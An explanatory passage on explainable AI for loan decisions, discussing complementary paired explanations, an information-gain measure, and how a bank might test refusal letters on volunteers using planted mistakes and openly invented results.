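Even people who ask for explanations may not find what they need. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that letting people explore a system freely does not guarantee they will learn what matters, and that the order in which they see information can affect how they interpret it. In the loan example, explanations on request are reasonable for extra detail but poorly suited to providing the facts an applicant needs to find a mistake.

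### Paired explanations

An accurate explanation can still lead people to a false conclusion about something it leaves out. Xuan and colleagues propose adding a second explanation that corrects the likely misunderstanding.

Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been €6,000 lower. She may conclude that debt was the most important factor. A chart of each factor's contribution could show that her income mattered more, but the chart alone might make her think that only a higher income would help. With both explanations, she can see which factor counted most and what change would have been enough for approval.

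Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation should add something new, avoid repetition and have enough in common with the first for people to connect them. It may also give a broader or more detailed view. They measure how much explanation *Y* adds to explanation *X* by

information gain = information in *Y* − information shared by *X* and *Y*

Suppose *Y* contains 8 units of information and shares 3 with *X*, so it adds 5. An explanation with 8 units that shares none would add all 8, but people might not see how it relates to *X*. The pair with the largest gain is therefore not always the best. The formula gives no standard way to count the information in a chart or a sentence, so it is more useful for thinking about explanations than for calculation.

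A warning about an explanation's limits takes less space than a second explanation. For example, a note could state that the explanation applies only to this applicant. But Xuan and colleagues argue that designers cannot list everything an explanation leaves out, and that a warning does not supply the missing information. They had not yet tested whether pairs of explanations work better than warnings, and they acknowledge that a complicated pair could overload people or affect their trust. At the bank, a second explanation would also take time to read and would reveal more about the scoring method.

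### Testing the loan letter

Before sending the letter to real applicants, the bank can test it on volunteers. Each volunteer plays an applicant and receives a file with that person's true income and debts. In half of the letters, the designer plants a mistake like the €6,000 debt. The volunteers then report any mistakes and say which change would have led to approval. Here are invented results for three letters:

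| Letter | Found the planted mistake | Identified a change that would have led to approval | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason code | 12% | 30% | 20 seconds |
| One page with the reasons and the data used | 62% | 74% | 2.5 minutes |
| Full scoring record | 70% | 51% | 11 minutes |

The full record does best on scrutability, the primary goal, but it takes far longer than the three-minute limit, so the bank chooses the single page. If 100 volunteers received each letter with a planted mistake, the 8-point difference between the page and the full record has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the page may be no worse.

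The designer also needs to count false alarms. If many volunteers report mistakes in letters that have none, the lender will have to pay staff to investigate the reports. Keeping costs low could justify a limit on false alarms, but not a letter that makes real mistakes harder to find.

Volunteers cannot tell whether the letter is faithful to the program, so the designer has to check. Removing the €6,000 debt from the applicant's data lowers the estimate from 14% to 9%, which confirms that the debt named in the letter affected the estimate. Repeating this check on a sample of other refusals would show how often the letters give a reason that did not affect the result.

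If none of the letters meets every minimum, the bank has to write a better one or lower a minimum. Lowering one usually shifts a burden from one party to another. For example, accepting a letter that fewer applicants understand may save the bank money but leave more applicants with refusals they could have corrected. The bank should therefore record who agreed to the change and why. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the program, because a letter that accurately explained the old version's decisions may give the wrong reasons for the new version's.
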